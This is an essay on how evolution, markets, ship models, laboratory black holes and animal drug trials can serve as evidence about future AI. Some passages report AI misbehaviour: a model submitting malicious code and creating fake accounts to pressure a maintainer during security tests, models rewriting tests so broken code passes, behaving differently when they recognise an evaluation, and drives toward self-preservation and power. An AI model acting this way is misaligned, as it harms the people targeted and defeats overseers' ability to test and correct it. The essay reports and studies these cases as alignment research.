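# Biological and social systems as evidence about future AI

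## Why AI researchers look to nature and society for evidence

Researchers who study the abilities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often take evidence from evolving species, brains, ecosystems, markets, companies and states, because many of the claims that matter most to them concern machines nobody has built. One such claim is that an AI far more capable than its makers will pursue goals they did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this in 2014, when no system existed that could test it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls this worry misalignment risk and describes how a system that combines a wrong goal with superhuman competence might seize power as a step towards that goal.

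An AI system is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what its developers intended. For example, a system meant to write working programs is misaligned in a small way if it learns to rewrite the tests so that broken programs pass. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), defines the opposite property, alignment, as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Small failures of this sort are familiar, but predictions about misalignment in far more capable systems are harder to assess because training has not yet produced such systems.

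Researchers usually run experiments on the thing they want to understand. Medical researchers test a drug on people who have the disease, and engineers build a pump, see how it fails, and fix it. Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers gain knowledge, compares their position to having to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine or treat. Waiting until the AI system exists is also a poor plan, because it might be dangerous enough that its developers get only one attempt at making it safe.

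Researchers can't observe or experiment on the future AI systems they want to understand. Nora Ammann, who cofounded a research programme on studying AI through biological and social systems, calls this the problem of epistemic access. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, she gave two reasons for it: the most worrying systems may not exist yet, and even if people could build them, they may not want to learn about something so powerful by trial and error.

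### Three ways to work without access

Ammann sorts research on future AI by how it gets round the missing access, and attaches to each approach the assumption it needs.

The most common way to study future AI is to experiment on present systems. Researchers look for failures in today's models, try out repairs and hope that the lessons carry over. They have to assume that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter to each lesson. A common defence of that assumption is that progress can be gradual. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use a model they trust to help check its successor, then use that successor to help check the next. The argument works like mathematical induction, so it fails if even one successor differs in a way that the check cannot detect.

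Other researchers start with the perfectly rational agent of decision theory and economics, work out what it would do, and assume that very capable AI will come close to it. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals uses this method. He argues that an agent would have reason to stay in operation, protect its goal and acquire resources almost whatever it ultimately wanted, because these things help with a very wide range of aims. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved theorems to this effect for Markov decision processes, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They represented any goal as an assignment of rewards to states and considered every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the environment has certain symmetries, the best strategy for most of the shuffled goals includes subgoals of Bostrom's kind. Developers do not choose goals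 at random, however, and the theorems do not show which of the possible goals training actually produces.

Ammann's programme studies intelligent behaviour in nature and society to learn what would also hold for AI. The premise is that some principles of intelligent behaviour hold across substrates, the physical materials that systems are made of, such as neurons or silicon chips. Ammann uses "intelligent" broadly. It covers an economy that allocates resources somewhat efficiently, a task that a single person would do badly, and a fertilised egg that develops into an organism with its parts in the right places. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum reasons similarly about extraterrestrial animals. Kershenbaum argues that evolution constrains what organisms do more tightly than what they look like, because function depends less on the details of the environment. Biologists can therefore say something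 about how aliens would behave without having observed any. For Ammann, it is enough if the principles mostly carry over to AI, and researchers can learn from the cases where they fail.

Shimi resists ranking experiments on present systems above the other two approaches, even though only the experiments involve real AI. Their results also apply to future systems only by analogy or by induction, the inference from past cases to new ones. *Trans Humeanism*, an essay by a researcher about to join Ammann's programme, connects the difficulty of alignment with David Hume's puzzle about induction. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, but past sunrises don't guarantee another. The puzzle matters more in practice for AI than for sunrises, because a more capable AI differs by design from all earlier ones.

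Hidden assumptions make the problem worse. Shimi (2022) gives an example from sociology in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. Anyone who relies on a randomised survey assumes that the thing under study does not depend on exactly who knows whom, even though the method looks neutral. Someone who tests a language model in a laboratory and draws conclusions about its successors makes similar assumptions, and may not notice them.

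Someone who experiments on a chatbot and someone who studies ant colonies both need to explain why their findings should carry over to future AI. Some explanations may be much better than others, and an analogy can provide anything from a loose hint to something close to a measurement. Matthew Barnett has criticised the use of analogies in arguments about AI. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ammann for Cognitive Revolution, avoids them when discussing existing models because they confuse more often than they help. He can test those models, though, and he conceded that some leap is unavoidable for systems that nobody can test.

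### When the inner workings do not matter

When people draw conclusions about one system from another, the source system is the one they can study and the target system is the one the conclusion is about. If someone argues that powerful AI will be hard to control because powerful companies are, companies are the source system and future AI is the target system. This argument depends on the shared-mechanism assumption that whatever makes companies hard to control will also operate in the AI. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that is relevant to the conclusion. For example, operators can copy an AI system but not a chief executive, which is a disanalogy if the conclusion is about how fast power can grow.

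Systems made of very different materials can share a mechanism. To explain how, Ammann relies on the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) separates a system's inner environment (its substance and organisation) from its outer environment (the surroundings in which it operates). He calls different inner environments functionally equivalent when they can do the same job. For example, a device that counts to a thousand needs at least a thousand distinct states and a way of stepping from each to the next. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc has 1,080 positions, and ten on-off switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so anyone who only wants the count can use either and ignore the difference.

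In some cases scientists can write the equivalence down. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with friction *c*, moves according to

*m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0*,

where *x* is the weight's distance from rest, *x′* its velocity and *x″* its acceleration. The electric charge *q* in a circuit with inductance *L*, resistance *R* and capacitance *C* follows

*L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0*.

This is the same equation in other letters, so an engineer can find out how the spring will settle by measuring a suitable circuit.

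Simon argues that we can ignore a system's inner workings when the behaviour we care about comes from how its parts are organised, "independently of all but a few properties of the individual components". For example, the power that reached his house from the early atomic station at Shippingport did not "simulate" power from a coal plant or a windmill. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, hold for all three, and the source makes no difference to a household.

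Ammann argues that intelligent behaviour is an abstraction of this robust kind. The whole approach depends on that claim, and the comparison with electricity makes it look stronger than it is. Physicists have equations that cover both the reactor and the windmill, but there are no equally well-established equations for intelligence, so researchers have to argue case by case that a brain or a market is organised like a neural network in the relevant ways.

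Simon's account also has a limit that bears directly on very capable AI. In normal use, a bridge behaves like a level surface, and drivers learn nothing about its materials. When somebody overloads it, what happens depends on those materials; the inner system, in Simon's phrase, will "show through". Two systems that behave alike under ordinary demands may therefore behave differently under extreme ones. An AI far more capable than its makers would face demands that no source system has faced.

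Much of the dispute about AI turns on whether three processes are organised alike:

- Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its error. If a network gives too low a probability to "Paris" as the capital of France, each adjustment nudges the numbers so that the probability rises.
- Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how much they reproduce. White hares on snow escape more predators than brown ones and leave more young, so later generations are whiter.
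- Within-lifetime learning is what a single animal or person learns between birth and death, as when a fox finds out which farmyard has a dog.

Gradient descent, natural selection and learning within an animal's lifetime all change something in response to success or failure. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, natural selection changes a population's genes, and within-lifetime learning changes one animal's brain. Whether these differences weaken the analogy depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

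### The PIBBSS fellowship

Few people know both AI and, say, evolutionary biology well enough to judge comparisons between them. Ammann and colleagues set up the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) to bring the two kinds of expertise together. In its first round, 20 fellows from fields such as neuroscience, physics, biology, economics and philosophy worked with 14 mentors from AI alignment for twelve weeks in the summer of 2022. The mentors proposed the projects so that analogies would be chosen for their relevance to AI researchers' questions. The fellows supplied enough detail about the biological or social systems to expose shallow analogies.

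Some fellows looked to other fields for methods. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying what happens inside densely connected networks, and fellows asked which of their techniques would help people look inside artificial ones. Another project drew on the history of temperature. People were once unsure whether temperature was one thing or several, and eventually learned to measure it. The fellow asked whether agency, the capacity to act towards goals, might also be a single measurable quantity.

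The organisers judged that between six and ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but regretted that too little of it was put in a form others could read. They also found it hard to turn insights from the fellows' fields into advice about current training methods. But the programme is still running. According to *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026), it has more than 73 alumni and planned to follow a summer round in London with another in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

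### What experiments could reach by late 2026

AI systems are now capable enough for researchers to test parts of the claim about unintended goals by experiment. Capable models do take serious actions that nobody intended, which is the easiest part of the claim to check. In July 2026 AISI found that models had acted against real people during its tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The model had been assigned to retrieve a protected piece of data, so the episode may show overly aggressive pursuit of that task rather than a lasting goal of the model's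 own.

Hägele and colleagues tested that distinction more directly. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and the score moves towards 1 as its mistakes become less consistent. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, the models' failures grew more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. In one family of models, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

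Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim. However, their models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which are much less capable than newer systems, and Shimi questions the induction from such models to vastly more capable ones.

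A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It is less clear how this awareness affects behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it describes as tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 could take a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the instructions began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

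Believing that a situation is unreal can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations. That seems right, but how often a model would do the same outside a test remains an open question.

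No experiment has yet tested the central part of the claim, because no AI that surpasses its makers in all areas is available to study. Researchers cannot observe whether such an AI's unintended goals would be stable, whether it would conceal them, or whether its developers could still correct it.

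## When ship models and laboratory black holes count as evidence

Researchers studying future AI face a harder version of a problem in ship design. Engineers have to choose a ship's engines before there is a ship to test, and once it is built, it is late to change them. Since the 1870s, naval engineers have dealt with this by towing small models through tanks of water, and shipbuilders trust the results enough to spend large sums based on them. Some physicists have tried to learn about black holes in a similar way, by experimenting with flowing fluids and clouds of cold atoms, but other physicists disagree about whether those experiments are evidence about black holes at all.

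### Froude's law for model ships

A moving ship has to overcome friction along its hull and the resistance of the waves it raises. Many shipbuilders in the 1860s distrusted models, because nobody knew how to get from the drag on a small hull to the drag on a large one. The English engineer William Froude found out how. In 1867 he began towing models of two hull shapes, each in three sizes, and noticed that hulls of the same shape raised the same pattern of waves when their speeds were in proportion to the square roots of their lengths. Engineers now express this with the Froude number,

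*F = v/√(lg)*,

where *v* is the ship's speed, *l* its length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Two hulls of the same shape with the same *F* make the same waves relative to their size.

The rule follows from how water waves travel. In deep water, a wave of length *λ* moves at √(*gλ*/2π). The waves behind a ship travel at the ship's speed, so a ship at speed *v* trails waves of length *λ* = 2π*v*²/*g*. Dividing by the ship's length *l* gives *λ/l* = 2π*F*², so *F* alone determines how many waves fit along the hull.

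Suppose the planned ship is 100 metres long and will travel at 10 metres a second, or about 19 knots. Its Froude number is 10/√(100 × 9.81), which is about 0.32. A model one twenty-fifth the size is 4 metres long and reaches the same Froude number at 2 metres a second. The ship makes waves 64 metres long and the model makes waves 2.56 metres long, which is 64% of the hull's length in both cases. When the Froude numbers match, wave resistance grows with the cube of the length, if we ignore the small difference between fresh and salt water. So if the wave resistance on the model is 10 newtons, the wave resistance on the ship will be 10 × 25³ = 156,250 newtons.

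Friction scales differently. It depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the flow's momentum with the fluid's stickiness. To match the ship's Reynolds number, the model would have to travel at 250 metres a second. No towing tank can match both numbers at once, so Froude towed flat planks to measure how friction varies with length, speed and surface. If it takes 30 newtons to pull the model and, based on the plank data, 20 of them are due to friction, the engineer scales up only the other 10, then adds the friction calculated for the full-sized hull.

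The model therefore differs from the ship in a way that greatly affects the conclusion, but it is still excellent evidence. Engineers know which part of the drag follows which law, so they can correct for the difference. They also know that many other differences are harmless, such as Froude's use of paraffin wax for his models. And Froude could check his method on a real ship. In the early 1870s the Royal Navy towed a full-sized warship, HMS *Greyhound*, and its resistance agreed well with his prediction from a model.

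### Black holes that nobody can measure

Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off faint heat radiation. The predicted temperature is

*T = ħκ/(2πk)*,

where *κ* measures the strength of gravity at the horizon, the boundary from which not even light escapes, and *ħ* and *k* are constants of nature. Heavier black holes have weaker gravity at the horizon and are colder. According to *Observing Hawking radiation in Bose-Einstein condensates via correlation measurements* (2012), a black hole left by a collapsed star would be at most about a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. The faint afterglow of the early universe, which fills all of space, is at about three degrees and drowns out anything so cold. Very small black holes would be hotter, but astronomers haven't found any.

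Hawking's calculation also has a weak point, known as the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches the wavelength of radiation as it moves away from the horizon, so radiation that arrives far away with an ordinary wavelength must have started with one shorter than the Planck length, the scale below which physicists expect the theories Hawking used to break down. If the unknown physics at that scale interferes, there may be no radiation.

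In 1981 the physicist William Unruh noticed that sound in a moving fluid obeys equations of the same form as those Hawking had used. If a bath drained so fast that the water at the plughole outran sound, noise from below the plughole could never travel up against the flow, just as light can't leave a black hole. Unruh called such a system a dumb hole, in the sense of mute. The same mathematics predicts that the edge of a dumb hole gives off a faint hiss with a heat-like spectrum.

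The fluid has its own version of the trans-Planckian problem. The calculation treats the fluid as continuous, but it relies on sound waves shorter than the gaps between the fluid's atoms. An experimenter can therefore test, at least in a fluid, whether the radiation survives when the theory used to predict it fails at small scales.

Several groups have built dumb holes. The early ones used water tanks, where experimenters have to trigger the effect with incoming waves. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, note that a black hole's radiation can only be spontaneous, so the tanks match black holes less closely. Jeff Steinhauer, a physicist at the Technion in Israel, reported the first spontaneous radiation from a dumb hole in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015).

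Steinhauer's group then improved the apparatus and measured the temperature. Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, describe a Bose–Einstein condensate of 8,000 rubidium atoms, so cold that they behave as one quantum fluid. The group moved a step of laser light along the cloud at a constant speed. Relative to the step, the atoms pour over it like water over a waterfall. They approach at 0.23 millimetres a second, slower than the local speed of sound (0.52). They leave at 0.90, faster than the speed of sound on that side (0.31), so sound beyond the step can't get back to it.

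In Hawking's theory, the radiation comes in pairs, with one member escaping while its partner falls in. The radiation itself is hard to distinguish from other disturbances, but few other processes would link what happens outside the horizon with what happens inside, so the group looked for that link. They repeated the experiment 7,400 times, recorded the density of the cloud each time, and found that fluctuations on one side of the horizon were correlated with fluctuations on the other. From the flow alone, they had calculated a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the correlations matched the heat spectrum for that temperature with no adjustable parameters. Nobody could do this with a real black hole, because it requires looking at both sides of the horizon.

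The result can be disputed even as a result about atoms. Isoard and Pavloff (2019), in *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate*, calculated that in their model of such a condensate the radiation departs noticeably from a heat spectrum. They also point out that the laws of black hole thermodynamics require a real black hole's radiation to be thermal, while no general principle requires this of a fluid. Other kinds of dumb hole have followed, and *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026) mentions versions in optical fibres and in a chain of ten superconducting circuits. But nobody can yet directly observe the radiation from a real black hole.

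Physicists disagree sharply about what experiments on laboratory black holes show. Balbinot and Fabbri (2025) write in *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* that such experiments have verified Hawking's prediction, "although in an indirect way". Daniel Harlow told *Quanta* magazine in 2016 that they "won't teach us anything about black holes".

### From sound to black holes

Matching equations can't settle this disagreement. People can use a circuit to study a spring only because they have tested both and know that the same equation describes them, but nobody has tested whether Hawking's equations describe a black hole.

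Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that the experiments could still confirm Hawking radiation. They start from two models, one of the fluid and one of the black hole, each of which describes its system adequately under certain conditions. The models have the same mathematical form, so if experimenters put the fluid under the right conditions and see it radiate, they can translate the result into a claim about the black hole.

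So far this is an ordinary argument by analogy. Universality, the philosophers' term for behaviour that stays the same in systems with quite different constituents, is supposed to make it stronger. For example, magnets and boiling liquids can follow the same mathematical law near the point where they change state, although their atoms interact differently. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that, under certain conditions, physics at very short wavelengths makes almost no difference to Hawking radiation, whether in a fluid or in a black hole. If experimenters then find the effect in several unrelated media, they have evidence that the small-scale details don't matter. Universality plays the same role here as the shared-mechanism assumption does in arguments about AI.

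Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, turned the argument into a calculation. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which people hold beliefs with a credence between 0 and 1 and revise it by the rules of probability. Their model has four statements:

- *X*: very short wavelengths don't significantly affect Hawking radiation.
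- *M*: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
- *A*: the corresponding model describes the fluid adequately.
- *E*: experimenters observe the radiation in the fluid.

*X* makes both *M* and *A* more likely, and *A* makes *E* more likely. Nothing else connects the fluid with the black hole. Let *x* be the credence in *X*, *m* the credence in *M* if *X* is true, and *h* the credence in *M* if *X* is false. The overall credence in *M* is then

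*P(M) = xm + (1 − x)h*.

Seeing radiation in the fluid raises the probability that the fluid's model is right, and therefore the probability of *X*. Because *m* is larger than *h*, a higher *x* also raises the credence in *M*. Dardashti and colleagues prove that this always happens if the links are positive and *x* is neither 0 nor 1. Without *X*, nothing connects the fluid's model to *M*, so an experiment on atoms should not change anyone's beliefs about black holes, however closely the equations match.

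They also prove a limit on how much the experiments can raise the credence in *M*. Successes in more kinds of fluid push the credence in *X* towards 1, so the credence in *M* approaches *m*. The total gain can't exceed (1 − *x*)(*m* − *h*), where *x* is the credence in *X* before any experiment. In one of their illustrations, *m* − *h* is 0.8 and each success in a new kind of fluid multiplies the odds on *X* by 1.9. If *x* is 0.5, the first success adds about 12 percentage points to the credence in *M* and the fourth adds fewer than 5. The total gain can't exceed 40 points, however many experiments succeed.

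#### The charge of circularity

Crowther and colleagues think the argument is circular. It assumes that Hawking's model describes black holes adequately, and if that is true, black holes radiate. Physicists can support the corresponding assumption about the fluid with well-tested theories and measurements, but they have neither for the black hole. An experiment on atoms can confirm that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes.

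They raise the same complaint against the Bayesian version, arguing that drawing a link from *X* to *M* already presumes that what holds in fluids bears on black holes. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. Suppose one philosopher is fairly confident that anything organised like a human mind is conscious, even the population of China if its members passed signals to each other in the right pattern. Another philosopher gives this a credence of 0.01. If both then observe thousands of conscious humans, the calculation would make the doubter steadily more confident that the population of China would be conscious too. The doubter will reply that observing more humans does not address the question.

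This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that experiments on enough fluids could make Hawking radiation nearly certain. *X* requires that short wavelengths don't matter in fluids and that they don't matter in black holes either. If someone has a credence of 0.6 in the first claim and 0.3 in the second given the first, *x* is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Successful experiments in every possible fluid can raise the 0.6 to 1, but they can't raise *x* above 0.3, because no fluid experiment bears on the second step. Dardashti and colleagues calculate that *x* can rise to 1 because they assume that the different fluids are independent of each other if *X* is false. This leaves out the critics' main worry, that all fluids behave one way and black holes another.

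Judging by the same numbers, Crowther and colleagues seem to go too far when they deny that the experiments confirm anything. In the example, *x* rises from 0.18 to 0.3, which is a real gain, and giving the link a credence of 0.3 isn't the same as assuming it. Someone who gives the link no credence will learn nothing from the experiments, but would need a reason for being so certain that it doesn't hold.

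The theory linking laboratory black holes to real ones is shaky, though. Unruh and Schützhold's result depends on conditions that nobody has verified for real black holes, such as the shortest waves starting in their lowest energy state. It also assumes that one state of motion is special at extremely short wavelengths, which contradicts a basic principle of relativity. Crowther and colleagues point out that experiments make such a violation unlikely except under strict conditions.

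#### Galileo's mountains

Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a middle position. They treat the experiments as ordinary analogies of the kind the philosopher Mary Hesse described in 1963, and argue that such analogies can confirm claims about their targets. Hesse set three requirements. The source and target must resemble each other in a way people can recognise before anyone makes the argument. It must be seriously possible that their shared features are connected with the predicted one in the same way in both. And there must be no known difference that directly undermines the conclusion.

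Nappo and Cangiotti's main example is Galileo's 1610 argument that the Moon has mountains. Through his telescope, the line between the Moon's bright and dark parts looked jagged, and he compared this to sunrise on Earth, which lights up mountains while the valleys are still dark. Galileo had no independent proof that light and shadow worked the same way on the Moon, so by Crowther and colleagues' standard his argument was circular. Yet it seems to have given his conclusion some support. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that begging the question is a fault in a deductive proof but needn't be one in an argument from evidence.

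Galileo's example shows that an analogy can have value even when it rests on an unproved assumption of uniformity. But it is a more favourable case than the dumb holes, as Nappo and Cangiotti partly concede. They borrow the philosopher Paul Bartha's distinction between abductive and predictive analogies. In an abductive analogy, researchers see similar effects in the source and the target and infer similar causes, as Galileo did after seeing the jagged line on the Moon itself. In a predictive analogy, they know of similar causes and infer a similar effect that nobody has observed in the target. Arguments from dumb holes are predictive, as are those from drug tests on engineered mice and most arguments about future AI. Galileo's observation could have counted against him, since the line might have been smooth. A purely predictive analogy has no such check, so its strength depends almost entirely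 on whether the source and the target really share the mechanism.

Nappo and Cangiotti give two reasons for thinking that black holes don't differ from fluids in some way that would undermine the analogy. The first is Unruh's remark that it is "hard to imagine what that something could be". This is weak, because physicists have no tested theory of the scale at which the difference would arise, so it would be hard to imagine even if it existed. The second, better reason is that Unruh showed one can treat both systems as amplifiers, whose quantum noise depends only on their large-scale, classical behaviour. This helps to justify the step from water waves to quantum radiation, but as Nappo and Cangiotti admit, it does not rule out that the theory itself fails for black holes.

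The two accounts also imply different choices of experiment. According to the Bayesian model, physicists learn more about black holes from an experiment when they are less sure of the fluid's model beforehand, so a poorly understood fluid such as superfluid helium-3 should be more informative than a familiar condensate. Nappo and Cangiotti reject this because an experimenter who didn't understand the medium well couldn't tell whether a signal was the analogue of Hawking radiation. They would rather make conditions in the fluid closer to those around a black hole and repeat the test in a variety of familiar media. This is sensible, and researchers choose laboratory animals in the same way.

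#### Where the starting credences come from

In June 2026, two of the original critics raised a different objection in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2026). It concerns priors, the credences that people hold before they see the evidence. People who start from different priors reach similar credences if they have plenty of data. When data are scarce, as they are for the fluid experiments, the results mostly reflect the priors. How much the experiments confirm depends heavily on *x* and on the difference between *m* and *h*, and no fluid experiment measures that difference.

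Linnemann and Wüthrich compare this with the study of gravitational waves, ripples in space that arrive from colliding black holes. Researchers in that field also began with priors that were close to guesses. They published the priors, tested how much the results changed under other choices, and collected more data when the results were sensitive to the choice. After many detections, they could replace the guesses with statistics about the population of collisions, which lowered one mass estimate from 45 to 38 times the mass of the Sun. *m* and *h* can't be corrected in this way because nobody has a catalogue of radiating black holes.

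They also see a dilemma. If the priors come from speculative theory, they don't deserve enough confidence for the result to count as confirmation. If they come from a well-established theory of quantum gravity, that theory would already establish whether black holes radiate, and the fluid experiments would add nothing. But evidence for a theory can be partial, and a theory that physicists half believed could justify a moderate *x* and still let the experiments add support. We don't have such a theory now, so I would call the experiments weak evidence. So far their main value is showing that the effect is robust in fluids.

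### How much support an analogy can give

Bartha distinguishes three grades of support that an analogy can give a conclusion. Strong support justifies accepting the conclusion, much as a good direct experiment would. Incremental support makes the conclusion more probable without settling it. Plausibility means only that the conclusion deserves to be taken seriously and investigated. Froude's ship models give strong support. Nappo and Cangiotti argue that dumb holes give incremental support, but Crowther and colleagues argue that they establish only plausibility.

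Bartha himself doubts that arguments by analogy can confirm in the Bayesian sense. Evidence confirms a claim if learning it raises the claim's probability, but the facts behind an analogy are usually already known. When the philosopher Thomas Reid argued from life on Earth to life on other planets, his readers already knew that the Earth was inhabited, so they learned no new fact that could raise the probability of his conclusion. Bartha thinks such an argument can only justify giving the conclusion a starting probability that isn't negligible. Dardashti and colleagues answer that an experiment on a dumb hole does produce new facts. They are right, but their answer doesn't help arguments about AI that rest on well-known facts about evolution or history.

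John Norton, a philosopher of science, goes further and denies that there are general rules for good analogies. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that facts about the particular subject justify each inference. Galileo's argument was good because light casts shadows on the Moon as it does on Earth, and Froude's because of how gravity acts on water. If Norton is right, counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy is good, and nobody can assess one without knowing about both systems. His view gives less guidance when the decisive fact is unknown, as it is for black holes and future AI, but it does identify what researchers should try to find out.

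A simplified version of the Bayesian formula makes this easier to see. Suppose the facts about the source are known and someone wants to know how confident to be in a claim about the target. Let *x* be the credence that the shared-mechanism assumption holds. If it holds, the claim is true. If it fails, the source is no guide, and the claim has whatever credence *h* it deserves on other grounds. Adding the two cases, each weighted by its probability, gives

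*credence in the claim = x × 1 + (1 − x) × h = x + (1 − x)h*.

This is the earlier formula with *m* = 1. The analogy raises the credence above *h* by *x*(1 − *h*).

In an illustrative case where *h* = 0.2, someone who gives the shared mechanism a credence of *x* = 0.3 should give the claim 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, more than twice the 0.2 it would have without the analogy. Someone with *x* = 0.05 should give it 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, only slightly more than 0.2. The two may agree on every fact about the source. For a model ship, physics and a century and a half of trials put *x* close to 1, so the value of *h* hardly matters.

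The result also depends on *h*. Many physicists already believe in Hawking radiation because theorists have derived it in several ways. If their *h* is 0.9, an *x* of 0.3 raises their confidence only to 0.93. An analogy raises confidence most for people who have few other grounds for believing the claim, and a badly chosen *x* also distorts their estimates most. If the shared mechanism would make the claim likely rather than certain, a lower probability, *m*, replaces the 1 in the formula. With *m* = 0.8, the 0.44 becomes 0.38.

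The formula can't supply *x*, and Norton would doubt that a single number can always represent real ignorance, but the formula does show where an argument needs support. More detail about the source raises *x* only if it makes it more likely that the same mechanism operates in the target. For Froude, the theory of waves and the trial with HMS *Greyhound* provided that support. An argument about future AI needs similar support, such as a theory that covers both the source and the target or a test on existing AI systems.

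## How often results from laboratory animals carry over to people

Drug developers give a drug to mice or rats with an artificial version of a disease, and if the animals improve, they may try it on patients. They eventually learn whether many of their conclusions from animals were right, which physicists can't do for their conclusions about black holes. Drug developers reason this way so routinely that reviewers can count how often results in animals carry over to people.

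### What the success rates measure

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) combined 122 systematic reviews covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments. For each treatment, they looked up the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomised trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment) and any official approval. Treatments need time to progress, so the main figures cover only the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Of these, 50% reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% gained approval. The rates varied a lot between diseases. Of the 166 treatments for circulatory disease, including stroke, 1% gained approval, compared with 20% of the cancer treatments, though there were only 15 of those.

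The same review contains a much more encouraging number. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, Ineichen and colleagues compared how often the studies came out positive. In total, 79% of the animal studies did, as did 62% of the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials. They then calculated a ratio for each treatment,

*ratio = share of human studies that were positive / share of animal studies that were positive*,

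and pooled the ratios. The result was 0.86, which they call 86% concordance.

The ratio compares the share of human studies that are positive with the share of animal studies that are positive, and is easily mistaken for the chance that a drug that works in animals will work in people. Suppose 80% of animal studies and 40% of human studies of one drug are positive, while for another drug the shares are 40% and 80%. The ratios are 0.5 and 2. Pooled with equal weight on the logarithmic scale that is usual for ratios, they give 1, although the animal studies were a poor guide to both drugs.

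The ratio also includes small early human studies, many without a control group. If we divide the overall share of positive randomised trials by the share of positive animal studies, we get 0.64. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that animal studies and early human studies have the same weaknesses. Melatonin and stem cells for stroke, for example, looked promising in both but haven't become standard care.

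The 5% figure can leave out drugs that work, because a company may abandon one if it can't pay for the trials or expects too few buyers, as Sueur (2026) points out in *The 5% Problem*. Sueur also describes the figure as the share of treatments approved after succeeding in animals, but Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments tested in animals, whatever the result. For 49 of these treatments, the first human study came before the first published animal study, so it can't have relied on published animal results.

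The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) followed up rodent studies of treatments for sudden injuries and classified 83 drugs that had reached human trials. Only three (3.6%) were new drugs that regulators had approved for the condition tested in the animals. Another four had succeeded with caveats, and 29 had been approved for another condition. If all of these count as successes, the rate is 43%.

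None of these figures shows how drugs that fail in animals would do in people. Developers rarely test those drugs in people, so nobody knows how many would have worked. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper in a dispute about why drugs fail in trials, acknowledges this gap in its data.

Safety tests allow a better estimate of how often animal results carry over, because some drugs go on to human trials despite signs of harm in animals. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* cites an industry analysis of 182 drugs. When animals had shown a toxic effect, people showed it in 43% of cases. When animals had shown none, people showed none in 86% of cases, and the study concludes that a clean result in animals "strongly predicts" a clean result in people. But according to *Six decades of evidence*, the animal tests in that analysis detected 48%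 of the toxic effects that occurred in people and correctly ruled out 84% of those that did not. Together, these figures imply that harm occurred in only about 20% of cases, so always predicting safety, without any animal data, would have been right about 80% of the time. The animal tests were therefore useful, but a clean result was much weaker evidence of safety than the 86% suggests. It lowered the probability of harm from about 20% to 14%, while a toxic result raised it to 43%.

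### When the animal result itself is wrong

A drug that appeared to work in mice may fail in patients because people differ from mice, or because it never actually worked in mice. Only the first kind of failure is evidence against the analogy between mice and people.

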